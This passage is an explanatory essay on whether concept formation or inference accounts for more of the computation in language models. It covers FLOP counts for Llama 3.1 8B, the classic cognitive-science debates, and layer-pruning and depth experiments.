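# Concept formation or reasoning: where the computation goes in capable AI systems

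## What is being asked, and how can computation be counted?

A system that solves problems has to represent the situation in useful categories and draw conclusions from that representation. Artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, do both. Which of the two takes more of the computation in a capable network is an open question, partly because it is hard to decide what to count.

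Diagnosing a car that won't start takes both concepts and reasoning. A mechanic hears rapid clicking, sees that the headlights are dim, and recognises a weak battery, a category that also includes cars that make no sound and cars that crank slowly on cold mornings. The mechanic then reasons about the cause. The battery is a month old, so age is an unlikely cause, and something is probably draining it or failing to charge it. After a jump start the voltage stays low while the engine runs, which points to the alternator, and in that case another new battery would soon go flat too. An apprentice who lacks the category has to test the starter, the fuel supply and the ignition one after another to get as far as the mechanic did by listening. A good category saves a lot of inference, but the mechanic needed years of work on broken cars to learn this one.

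A concept, or category, is an internal representation that groups different inputs so that later computation can treat them alike. An inference step takes represented contents and yields a new conclusion that a later step can depend on. "Concept formation" can mean learning a representation during training, as the mechanic did over those years, or computing it for a particular input at run time, as the mechanic does on hearing the clicks. Philosophers dispute whether concept formation and inference differ in kind, but one can often tell them apart in a given case.

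Concept formation at run time is less familiar, and Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a square grid, so the words' positions had nothing to do with their ordinary meanings. They then generated a string of words by moving from neighbour to neighbour, and gave it to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with about eight billion adjustable numbers. Once the string was long enough, grid neighbours had moved close together in the model's internal representations. In a version with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were still close together in an early layer, as the ordinary meanings learned in training would suggest, but almost opposite each other in a late layer, where the representations followed the ring in the prompt.

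### How a transformer computes

Llama is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which in Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer then adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running sum, called the residual stream, as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and a later layer can read whatever an earlier layer has added.

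A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. At each token it computes a query, compares it with a key from every earlier token, and brings over more of the content of those tokens whose keys match well. Many attention heads do this side by side. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms each position separately, without looking at the others. If h is the residual stream as it enters a layer, the equations that Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out come to this, apart from a rescaling step before each part:

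h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it runs. A feature is a direction in those activations that represents one property or concept. For example, an activation vector that points strongly along the "weak battery" feature represents the case as one involving a weak battery.

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the model's layers, and it produces the next token. The model appends that token to the text and runs again, so a hundred-word answer takes more than a hundred passes. Within a pass, each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced, so a model with 32 layers can perform only a limited number of steps that depend on one another, however wide the layers are.

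### The bill for one token

Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer is matrix multiplication, which makes it easy to count. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. Multiplying a vector by a matrix takes two FLOPs for every number in the matrix, one multiplication and one addition. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the model family, lists the 8B model as having 32 layers, a width of 4,096, an MLP width of 14,336, 32 attention heads, 8 key-value heads and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives formulas for the FLOPs used in training. Training takes three times as many FLOPs as a forward pass, so dividing the results by three gives the count for a forward pass.

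Each MLP in Llama uses three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336. Each attention layer uses four matrices. The query and output matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, while the key and value matrices are only 4,096 by 1,024 because four query heads share each key-value head.

| Part of the model | Parameters in use | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|
| MLPs | 32 × 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 = 5.64 billion | 11.3 billion |
| Attention projections | 32 × 2 × 4,096 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 1.34 billion | 2.7 billion |
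| Output layer | 4,096 × 128,000 = 0.52 billion | 1.0 billion |
| Comparison with one earlier token | none | 0.52 million |

The first three rows add up to about 15 billion FLOPs, and the MLPs account for three quarters of that. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* offers the shortcut of doubling the number of parameters, which would give 16 billion. The shortcut's figure is higher because it also counts the table that turns incoming tokens into vectors, where the model only looks up entries and does no multiplication.

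The computation in the last row is small for short texts but grows with their length. For every earlier token, each layer computes a match between query and key and then mixes in that token's content. Together these steps take 4 × 4,096 FLOPs per layer, or 524,288 over the 32 layers. With a thousand tokens of context, this adds about 3 per cent to the total. At roughly 21,500 tokens, it equals all the computation in the MLPs. At 131,072 tokens, the longest training sequence that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists, it would reach 69 billion FLOPs, six times the MLP computation.

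MLPs and attention can each contribute to both concept formation and inference, so it would be a mistake to count all MLP computation as concept formation and all attention as inference. That count would put concepts ahead by about four to one for short texts. For a given pattern of attention, a head's output is a weighted sum of what it took from other positions, as the equations of Elhage and colleagues show. But a conclusion often requires more than a sum. For example, "The charging system is suspect" follows from the weak battery and the battery's recent date together, and from neither alone. Combining the two into something new takes a nonlinear operation, which the MLP provides, so an MLP can carry out part of an inference. Attention can also help to build a concept. In the experiment of Park and colleagues, the words before and after "apple" were at other positions in the prompt, and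 only attention could bring information about them together.

This way of counting also gives absurd results. The same model answering the same question would be doing mostly concept work when given a two-page document and mostly inference when given a book.

Training compute is also hard to classify. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. By Epoch AI's shortcut, the model uses about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOPs to produce one token, so the training compute would be enough to produce some 47 trillion tokens. Counting all of it as concept formation would decide the question before any of the model's answers were examined. But training also shapes the weights that carry out inferences, and there is no obvious way to divide the compute between concept formation and reasoning. The training text was roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics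 and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent multilingual. Dividing the compute by type of text would not work either, since a model can learn from a page of mathematics both what a prime number is and how to prove something about one.

### Other things to count

Operations are one of six measures that researchers use, explicitly or not, when they compare the two sides.

- Operations, in FLOPs. They give the cost of a component, whatever the component is doing.
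- Parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and the model stores. In a model like Llama 3.1 8B they track operations closely. In a mixture of experts, which holds many MLP blocks and uses only a few for each token, they come apart. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists a version of the Qwen3 model with 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.4 billion are active for any one token.
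- Depth, the number of successive layers that a result needs. It matters most for chains of dependent steps.
- Tokens written before the answer. Each one costs another forward pass, so a long written chain of thought can outweigh everything else on the bill.
- Share of activation variance, which is how much of the variation in a model's activations, over many inputs, goes with a given property. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, compute it by predicting the activations from the property with a linear regression and recording the fraction of variance that the prediction explains.
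- Loss of performance after ablation, that is, after removing a component or a direction to see which abilities suffer.

Ablation comes closest to testing what the model needs. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed single attention heads from one late layer of Qwen3-8B and tested the model on school arithmetic problems. For most heads, accuracy hardly changed, but for a few it fell by about 60 percentage points, even though the model has more than a thousand heads and each accounts for a tiny part of the operations. Those few heads are necessary for the task, but this doesn't show that the reasoning happens in them. The model also had to write out its answers, so removing a head it needed to produce orderly text at all could cause the same loss.

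The measures can disagree even in a network small enough to understand completely. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer network to report two properties of strings of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether four other digits added up to an odd number. The network learned both perfectly, and each property determined exactly one output. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy property explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent.

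The easy property is ten times as important as the hard one when measured by share of variance. The hard property ranks higher when measured by depth, because the network only needs to pass the easy property along, while no single linear step can tell odd from even, and the smallest network that can do it is both deeper and wider. The two should rank equally when measured by ablation, since erasing either one would reduce one output to guesswork. Part of the gap in variance comes from the order of learning. Training the network on the hard property first narrowed the gap, though the network still ended up computing the same two things. Variance therefore depends partly on a model's training history, not only on the computation the model performs.

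In a full-sized language model, too, ablating representations that account for little of the activation variance can cause a large loss of ability. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studies the J-space, the small set of internal representations that a model is ready to put into words. In the main experiments, the J-space never accounted for more than a tenth of the activation variance. When it was suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with the more complex kinds of internal reasoning.

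*CID: Measuring Cognitive Work Through Semantic State Change* (Fulbright, 2026) proposes a single measure that could apply to both concept formation and reasoning. It measures cognitive work by how far a representation moves between input and output, with the distance scaled so that movement in an unusual direction counts for more. Fulbright leaves empirical validation to future work. Oddly, a perfect translation should score zero because it preserves meaning, however many operations the translator needed. And since forming a concept and drawing a conclusion both move a representation, distance alone would not distinguish them.

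### What experiments compare instead

Few experiments measure concept formation directly. Most compare reasoning with something easier to test. The most common choice is recall, which means producing a stored fact or association in one step. For example, *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) compares activity during factual recall with activity during linguistic puzzles.

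Recall is an imperfect substitute for concept formation. To answer that Paris is the capital of France, a model must already represent France and capital cities, but it learned those concepts in training, and a recall test does not measure the computation that took. Many stored facts, such as a minor politician's date of birth, also take up parameters without grouping anything, so if parameters are the measure, recall overstates how much goes to concepts. The reasoning condition usually includes concept formation too. A typical linguistic puzzle gives a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to discover that a certain ending marks the plural before using it in any deduction. That discovery is concept formation, so it is misclassified if the whole puzzle is counted as reasoning.

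Other studies distinguish reasoning from perception, mostly with visual puzzles. They check whether the model has correctly registered what is in the picture and attribute the remaining errors to reasoning. But a model can report every coloured square in a grid accurately and still not group some of them as an enclosure or a path. Its answer will then be wrong because it lacked the category, but the error will look like faulty reasoning. Similarly, the apprentice can hear the clicking and not know that it means a weak battery.

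## What are the competing views?

Cognitive scientists argued about concepts and reasoning long before large neural networks existed, mostly in relation to programs that followed hand-written rules. Some held that thinking is almost entirely a matter of finding the right categories, and others that it is a search through possibilities. Some philosophers doubt that concept formation and reasoning differ in kind, and others draw the line between them elsewhere.

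### A chessboard and a multiplication

*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, uses a puzzle to show how much a change of representation can reduce search. Two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, leaving 62 squares, and the question is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the board exactly. One way to settle it is to try every arrangement. An intact board has 12,988,816 complete coverings, which gives some idea of how many partial arrangements a blind search of the cut board might try before giving up. Another way is to count the colours. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each, and the covering is impossible.

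The deduction takes a few easy steps. The hard part is seeing that colour matters in a problem about shapes. On a plain grid, the solver would have to invent the category, for example by sorting the squares by whether row number plus column number is odd or even. This is concept formation at run time, because it sorts the 62 squares into two groups, and the rest of the argument depends only on which group each square is in.

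Anyone who has finished primary school has all the concepts needed to multiply 4,837,216,905 by 7,290,518,364. The school method still requires 100 products of single digits and about as many additions, and no way of looking at the two numbers makes the answer obvious. A better method, which Anatoly Karatsuba found in 1960, helps a little. If the numbers are a × 10⁵ + b and c × 10⁵ + d, the middle term ad + bc equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd. Since the calculation needs ac and bd anyway, three half-length multiplications replace four. That still leaves at least three quarters of the digit products to compute.

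Memory can't replace the steps either, because there are about 4 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, or five billion for every parameter of Llama 3.1 8B. But the 100 digit products are independent, so a wide enough machine could compute them all at once, whereas a carry can run from the rightmost digit to the leftmost. A problem with many steps may therefore need less depth than its number of steps suggests.

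Any general answer about whether categories or inference matter more depends on the mix of problems. Categories would look decisive on a test made up of chessboard puzzles, and inference on one made up of multiplications.

### The case for categories

In *High-level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) criticize the artificial intelligence of their day for leaving out what they call high-level perception, which means making sense of a situation in terms of concepts. Their examples range from hearing sadness in a voice to understanding one political scandal in terms of another. They argue that programmers did this perceiving themselves when they wrote their programs' representations by hand. The programs they criticize include BACON, which was meant to model scientific discovery, and the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), which finds analogies.

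Suppose a program has to find the law that connects a planet's distance from the sun with the length of its year, and its programmers give it a table with only those two columns. The program then only has to find that the square of the year's length is proportional to the cube of the distance. Somebody has already decided that the planet's colour, brightness and moons don't matter, and that decision may have been the hard part of the problem.

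Chalmers and his co-authors also reject the idea that a separate "representation module" will some day supply such tables. They hold that perception can't be separated from the rest of cognition even in principle, because the right way to see a situation depends on the context. Their preferred model, a program called Copycat, solves letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should mrrjjj change to?" On its own, mrrjjj is a string with some repeated letters. But abc goes up in even steps, so someone comparing the two starts to look for steps in mrrjjj as well, and finds them in the group lengths of one, two and three. The answer mrrjjjj, with a last group of four, then comes almost at once.

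Hofstadter goes much further in his essay "Analogy as the Core of Cognition", published in *Presidential Lectures*. He writes that reasoning and problem-solving lie "far indeed from the core of human thought". In his view, a concept is a bundle of analogies, and thinking is moving from one bundle to the next. The concept of a shadow covers the dark patch behind a tree, the dry land behind a mountain range and the position of a young swimmer whose mother went to the Olympics. People extend it to new cases without effort, and no rule sets its limits. Concepts also combine into larger ones, a process he calls chunking. Unlike a beginner, who sees a crowded board, an experienced chess player sees groups of pieces with a strategic meaning and so finds good moves almost immediately.

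Hofstadter's account of the chess player is convincing, but his claim about all thinking is persuasive partly because he uses "analogy" broadly. He counts both recognizing a situation and moving from one concept to another as analogies. Others would call many of those moves inferences, so his claim that analogy is nearly everything doesn't show that inference takes little computation. It is also hard to see how chunking would help with the multiplication, beyond making each of the hundred products quicker. Hofstadter acknowledges that his view may be too ambitious.

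Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), who built SME, replied to the 1992 attack in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*. They agree that the results of a comparison depend heavily on the representations that go into it, but deny that this makes building representations inseparable from comparing them. A system can build part of a representation, use it, and go back to build more. Even when the two processes alternate in this way, a researcher can still study each by itself.

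SME compares a description of a familiar case with a description of a new one, each a set of statements about objects and relations. It first proposes matches between individual statements, then throws out inconsistent ones. An item in one description may correspond to only one item in the other, and if two statements match, the things they are about must match too. SME merges the remaining matches into a few overall mappings and ranks highest those that line up a whole system of connected relations. Anything in the familiar case that is missing from the new case becomes a candidate inference about the new case.

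PHINEAS, a larger program that uses SME, is an example of this alternation. It received a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick goes into cold water, but it had no theory of heat. It searched its store of explained examples, found one in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal, and used SME to carry that explanation over. The result was a new process, in effect heat flow, with temperature in the role of pressure. Here an inference produced a concept, and a separate module did the mapping.

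PHINEAS is good evidence against inseparability but weaker evidence against the complaint about ready-made representations. Forbus and colleagues point out that other programs wrote many of the descriptions SME has worked on, and that its inputs usually include irrelevant and misleading material. But the description of the brick already marked temperature as the quantity to watch. SME's matching also takes little computation, since the work grows only polynomially with the size of the descriptions. If finding an analogy takes so little work once the descriptions exist, most of the computation may well go into building them, as the critics said.

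### The case for search

According to Newell and Simon, a solver has a problem when it has a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates, but doesn't know how to generate one that will pass. It therefore has to produce candidates and modify them until one passes. Their heuristic search hypothesis is that symbol systems solve all problems this way, because a solver with limited resources can do only a little at a time and must keep choosing what to do next.

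The search can grow very fast. If each position offers B continuations and the solver looks D steps ahead, there are B to the power of D lines to examine. A chess search four moves deep, counting both players' moves, has 810,000 lines if each position offers 30 moves. Newell and Simon report that chess programs sometimes grew trees of a million branches, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Grandmasters search less mostly because they are selective. A player who considers three moves at each point has only 81 lines to examine at the same depth.

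They concede a good deal to the other side, writing that the amount of search "is not a measure of the amount of intelligence being exhibited". They attribute much of a chess master's skill to recognition, and estimate that a master may have to store about 50,000 patterns. They also thought brute-force search was an unpromising route to good chess, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with the help of enormous searches. Stored patterns and search can therefore substitute for each other. How a system divides its computation depends partly on which of the two its builders could provide with fewer resources.

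Newell and Simon suggest that search may also account for the chessboard example, because noticing the colours may only move the search from possible coverings to possible representations. Before thinking of colour, a solver may try counting rows or following the edge of the board, each a possible representation of the problem. If insight generally works like this, much of what looks like concept formation at run time is search. They offered this as a possibility and called the discovery of representations largely unexplored territory.

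Training is also a kind of search, because it adjusts a network step by step until its output passes a test. But it isn't inference, because the adjustments aren't conclusions drawn from anything the network represents. Training therefore doesn't support the claim that reasoning takes most of the computation.

The current case for search concerns test-time computation, the work a trained model does on a problem before it answers. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searched through future positions. Language models write out intermediate reasoning, and some systems also generate several solutions and choose among them. Proponents argue that a model may have every concept a problem requires and still need many steps to solve it, as in multiplication, and that it can take those steps only by using more computation.

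People debating online how far this will go disagree mainly about whether long chains of reasoning are difficult in their own right. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and one mistake ruins the result, it will get through a hundred steps only 37 per cent of the time. Some conclude that reliable long reasoning is a separate ability that models will acquire slowly. Others answer that even careful people make mistakes all the time and correct them. If the model catches nine out of ten of its mistakes and redoes those steps, its chance of getting through the hundred rises to about 90 per cent. On this view, a model that can reason for three steps and check its work has most of what it needs to reason for a thousand. Checking also takes computation, which would count as reasoning.

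### A different line

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, proposes a distinction that cuts across the one between concepts and inference. Shea calls a computational step faithful to content if its output is true, or at least likely to be true, when its input is. The step is content-specific if it is faithful only because of the particular contents of its input and output. Going straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" relies on a fact about dogs, so the step can't be used to draw conclusions about parrots. A non-content-specific step works the same way whatever it is about. "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" entail that Abe flies, and the same pattern is valid for meerkats.

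Both of these examples are inferences, but recognition can also be either content-specific or general. An image classifier has learned that certain patterns of pixels go with trains, which is content-specific knowledge. Another system might store every situation it has encountered and use the same distance formula to compare a new one with each of them. This general procedure would also group the new case with similar old ones.

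Content-specific steps are fast to run, but a network has to learn a separate response for each kind of input, and the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. General procedures can handle new inputs, but they take more processing, and a system with a large memory first has to identify which of its contents are relevant. Shea thinks that human concepts are so useful because the same concept can take part in both.

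Long multiplication combines the two. "Seven eights are fifty-six" is a particular fact, and a pupil can know it without knowing what six nines are. The routine of multiplying, writing down a digit and carrying the rest is the same for all digits. A pupil who knows a hundred such facts and the routine doesn't need to store the 4 × 10¹⁹ answers.

A transformer multiplies matrices in the same way whatever the text, so everything it does is general at the level of arithmetic. Shea instead applies the distinction between content-specific and general computation to the steps from one pattern of activation to another. In networks that classify images, these steps seem to be mostly content-specific, as the network detects edges, then shapes, then parts of objects. Transformers also have components that do something more general, such as tracking which words refer to the same thing. Shea treats the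 balance between the two kinds of computation as an empirical question.

His account of classification also supports a more radical argument, though he doesn't make it himself. When a layer goes from certain edges to "wheel", it draws a conclusion from represented contents, and later layers depend on that conclusion. The conclusion is only probably true given the edges, but the same holds when a mechanic infers a weak battery from a clicking noise. If that is enough for an inference, every feature above the lowest layers results from inference, and concept formation at run time is inference on a small scale. It would then make no sense to ask which of the two takes more computation, because they wouldn't be separate kinds of computation.

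I'd be wrong to say that the argument removes every difference.

Even if recognition and reasoning both consist of small inferences, they are organised differently. To recognise a train, a network runs through the same layers in the same order as for any other picture, and training has already settled what combines with what. A mechanic tracing a flat battery to the alternator chooses each check based on the result of the last one. We can therefore still ask how much computation goes into each kind of process.

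### Do language models need to create concepts?

Sceptics in online discussions of AI have revived the complaint about ready-made representations in a new form. They say that language models work with concepts that people made for them. Modular arithmetic, for example, builds on multiplication, which builds on addition, and people developed these concepts over centuries before any model learned them from human texts. On this view, a model that uses all of these concepts hasn't shown that it could have added a new one.

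The parallel with 1992 is only partial. SME received a finished description of each problem, whereas a language model receives text and has to build its own representation of the problem. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the model even rearranged its representations of familiar words to fit a grid that existed only in the prompt. So the complaint has some force against the claim that models invent lasting concepts, but much less against the claim that they form representations at run time.

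One proposed test is to remove angular momentum from the training data, leave in momentum and rotation, and see whether the model develops the missing concept when given problems that need it. Some participants expect a good reasoning model to identify position crossed with momentum as a quantity that keeps recurring. The test is awkward to design because physicists used angular momentum before they had the cross product, and it isn't clear which later ideas the experimenter would also have to remove.

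Another reply is that the missing ability hardly matters, because powerful new concepts are rare and spread slowly, and a system that made excellent use of those already in books could go very far. Some sceptics answer that models don't use existing concepts especially well either. The reply also affects how to interpret a model's computation. If people have already invented most of the concepts a model uses, its computation will include only the work of learning and applying them, so a small share for concepts wouldn't mean that they take little work to invent.

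The 2026 essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* argues that pattern recognition is important even in mathematics, where one would most expect inference to dominate. On its account, people learn formal reasoning with effort and do much of it with outside tools such as written equations, but find their way to a proof through intuition built up by experience. It cites DeepMind's systems for the International Mathematical Olympiad, which did better after they switched from searching in a formal language to reasoning in ordinary language. This is evidence that good mathematical reasoning needn't be formal, but not that the systems reasoned less, because a proof in ordinary language is also a chain of inferences.

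### What each view predicts

Most of these texts are older than the transformer, so the table's predictions about transformers are inferences from each view, not claims made in the texts.

| | Categories do most of the work | Inference or search does most of the work | The line runs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Most layers build and refine representations, and the answer follows quickly once these are right | Results that depend on one another need many layers in sequence, even when the model knows every fact involved | The same layers serve both, and the clearer division is between learned responses to particular contents and general procedures |
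| Scaling | More parameters and more varied training data help most, on reasoning problems too | Extra depth or extra steps help more than the same computation spent on width | Parameters help with particulars, and repeated use of the same layers helps with general procedures |
| Written reasoning | It helps when it redescribes the problem, and further length adds little | It helps more the longer the chain of dependent steps | It helps most when one procedure has to run many times |
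| Errors | They begin with a wrong representation and mostly disappear when someone supplies the right one | They occur even with the right representation and increase with the number of steps | They depend on whether the contents are familiar, unless the model has learned a general procedure |

The predictions about errors are the easiest to test, because an experimenter can give a model the right description of a problem and see whether its mistakes go away. Written reasoning is harder to interpret, because it can include changes of representation as well as deduction. For example, a model solving the chessboard problem might write "colour the squares alternately black and white", which changes the representation, and then finish with a few lines of deduction. An experimenter who measured reasoning by counting tokens would count both steps as reasoning.

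## Which layers and weights serve recall, and which serve reasoning?

A language model still runs when researchers remove whole layers, because the next layer can work with whatever is already in the residual stream. If reasoning needs a long series of dependent steps, it should degrade sooner than recall as more layers are removed.

### An early map with four stages

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted a single layer or swapped two neighbouring ones in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. These models were small even then, with at most 6.9 billion parameters. Compared with the originals on random stretches of text, the altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of the prediction accuracy. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, but deleting or swapping middle layers did little harm.

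They proposed four stages based on these and other measurements. In detokenization, the lowest layers join pieces of words into whole words and names, such as "alter" and "nator" into "alternator". In feature engineering, the next layers build features of what the text is about, but a next-token prediction read off at this depth is still far from the final one. Prediction ensembling begins about halfway up, where many neurons raise the probability of particular tokens and their effects add up. In residual sharpening, at the top, most of the specialised neurons lower the probability of unsuitable tokens.

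Later work supports the first stage. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports intervention experiments in which detokenization happened mainly in the early layers of every architecture tested. A linear readout of those layers also predicts whether the model will correctly put a split word back together.

By "inference" in "stages of inference", Lad and colleagues mean running the model, and none of the four stages is specifically for drawing conclusions. The first two, which take up about half the depth, look like concept formation at run time, and the other two turn the result into a word. The stages describe averages over random text, where the next token seldom depends on a deduction, so they don't show that reasoning uses no layers. Lad and colleagues also warn that the stages overlap and that particular kinds of token may be processed differently.

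### Removing half the layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of layers. To find a block the model might not need, they compared the vector x that enters a layer with the vector y that comes out n layers later:

distance = (1/π) × arccos( x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) )

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and ½ if they are at right angles. The researchers removed the block with the smallest distance, joined the layers on either side, and trained the model a little more to repair the join.

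They then tested the pruned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and university subjects. Llama-2 models kept most of their accuracy until 45 to 55 per cent of the layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came at about 35 per cent for Mistral 7B, 25 for Phi-2 and 20 for the Qwen models. But any pruning made Llama-2-70B worse at GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and at HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text.

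Gromov and colleagues considered two explanations. The deeper layers might be useful for reasoning, or they might matter whenever a model writes many tokens before it answers. To distinguish between them, they had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU. Its accuracy again held up under pruning, which they took as initial evidence that the deeper layers serve reasoning. The evidence is thin, though. Writing out the reasoning lowered the unpruned model's accuracy from about 69 to 43 per cent, so we can learn little from it about how pruning affects written reasoning that does help.

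### What the upper half of a model does

Csordás and colleagues asked whether models use their depth to build results on top of earlier results. They began by measuring how much each layer contributes, comparing the length of what it adds with the length of the residual stream it adds to:

relative contribution = ‖a + m‖ / ‖h‖

Here a is the output of attention, m the output of the MLP and h the stream as it enters the layer. In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten GSM8K problems, the contribution was steady through the first half of the layers, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. Some decline is expected because the stream vector grows longer as layers add to it, so an addition of the same length contributes proportionally less. But what the additions did also changed around the middle. Layers just before it tended to erase what was in the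 stream, while later layers mostly strengthened what was already there.

A layer that contributes little may still be useful, so the researchers also tested the effect of skipping layers. They ran a prompt once normally and once without a given layer, and measured how much the contributions of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed them a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little but affected the model's output about as much. The layers in the second half therefore seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of one another.

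In a variation, they skipped a layer only for tokens up to a chosen point and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had hardly any effect, except for a few at the very top.

A layer can matter a lot for one token and little for the next. Suppose a model has written "The fault is probably in the" and must now name a part. The lower layers have represented the symptoms, and the upper layers make "alternator" more likely than "battery" or "belt". Later tokens can use this work in two ways. They can read it from the residual stream through attention, but each layer can read only what the layers below it left at earlier tokens. A result that first appears at layer 60 is therefore available only to the few layers above it. The model can also write "alternator", which then enters at the bottom as a new token that every layer can use.

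The skipping experiment used the same text in both runs, so skipping a layer couldn't affect later tokens by changing a word. The result shows that upper layers add little to the residual stream that later tokens use. When a model generates its own text, the upper layers still affect everything that follows because they help determine each word.

### Do harder problems go deeper?

If a model solves a problem by combining partial results within a forward pass, problems with more steps should make more use of the higher layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, an average of the layer numbers weighted by how much each layer affects later tokens:

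d = Σ (l × e_l) / Σ e_l

Here l is the layer number and e_l is that layer's effect. If only layers 10 and 20 had an effect, and layer 20's was three times as large as layer 10's, the score would be 17.5.

They computed the score for MATH, a collection of competition problems graded by difficulty, and for MQuAKE, whose questions require a known number of factual steps. With 20 examples at each level, the score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of steps. The MATH result is weaker evidence because a harder problem may have a longer written solution without requiring deeper computation at any single token. MQuAKE's known step counts avoid that problem, but 20 examples could miss a small effect.

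For individual sums in Llama 3.1 8B, they also replaced the residual stream at one token and one layer with an average that carried no information about the problem. All the numbers in a sum mattered until about the middle of the model. If the model had worked through the sum in order, the numbers needed for later operations should have mattered up to higher layers than the others.

Their last test compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B with Qwen 2.5 14B. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller model's. Layers at the same relative height matched best, such as those a third of the way up each model. They concluded that the larger model mostly spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. However, the test could easily miss a new inference, because its error depends mainly on whatever makes up most of the activation vector. A new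 inference in the 14B model could be as inconspicuous as the hard property in the small network of Lampinen and colleagues.

Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have traced mechanisms that span several layers, so the absence of a general trend doesn't mean that models never combine results internally. However, when they trained small models from scratch on arithmetic and algebra problems, the models did use more layers for later steps in the four examples they examined. The effect was stronger when models were trained to predict only the answers, and in a looped model, which applies the same layers repeatedly. Fine-tuning Llama on such problems mostly failed to produce the effect. Transformers can therefore learn to use their depth for successive steps, but ordinary training on text seems to do little to encourage this.

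### Why deleting one layer can ruin a sum

The pruning experiments in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* appear to contradict the view that a model's upper half only refines predictions. Deleting a single middle or deep layer of Qwen3-8B sharply reduced its accuracy on the GSM8K math benchmark, in the worst cases by more than 50 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B was tested on finding the value that belongs to a given key, and its performance dropped only with the loss of its first few layers. The study concludes that retrieval depends on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones.

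The two sets of results are compatible because, in the GSM8K test, one wrong word can make the rest of the solution wrong. If removing an upper layer makes the model write 70 instead of 80, every later step starts from 70. Removing upper layers could therefore ruin a solution even if those layers only choose which digit to write.

The study singles out layers 6, 23 and 35, which don't fit a simple division by depth either. Layer 6 is in the lowest fifth of the model, and layer 35 is the last, which Gromov and colleagues found one should never remove. In the study's tests on Llama 3.1 8B and a version trained to imitate a reasoning model, deleting shallow and middle layers caused the worst losses on GSM8K.

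The results also depend on how a test is scored. When the researchers scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the model had to write its answer, deleting middle and deeper layers also lowered its score. The questions and the facts needed were the same, so some of what looks like reasoning in those layers may be the work of producing a usable answer. Papers also disagree about which tests measure reasoning. Gromov and colleagues count HellaSwag as a reasoning test, whereas *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers* counts it as commonsense knowledge and finds that it depends mostly on early layers.

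*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 200 arithmetic prompts such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", checking only the first token of the answer so that the model didn't have to write out a solution. With certain layers near the middle deleted, the model often got even that token wrong. It still wrote orderly text when layers were removed in the region where removal did the most harm, so bad writing can't explain all the losses. The model probably fails some word problems because it gets simple arithmetic wrong.

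Further training brought back only part of the ability. The researchers trained pruned models on GSM8K solutions that the full models had written, and adjusted all the remaining weights:

| Model | Before pruning | After pruning | Best after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | not reported here | 11.3% |

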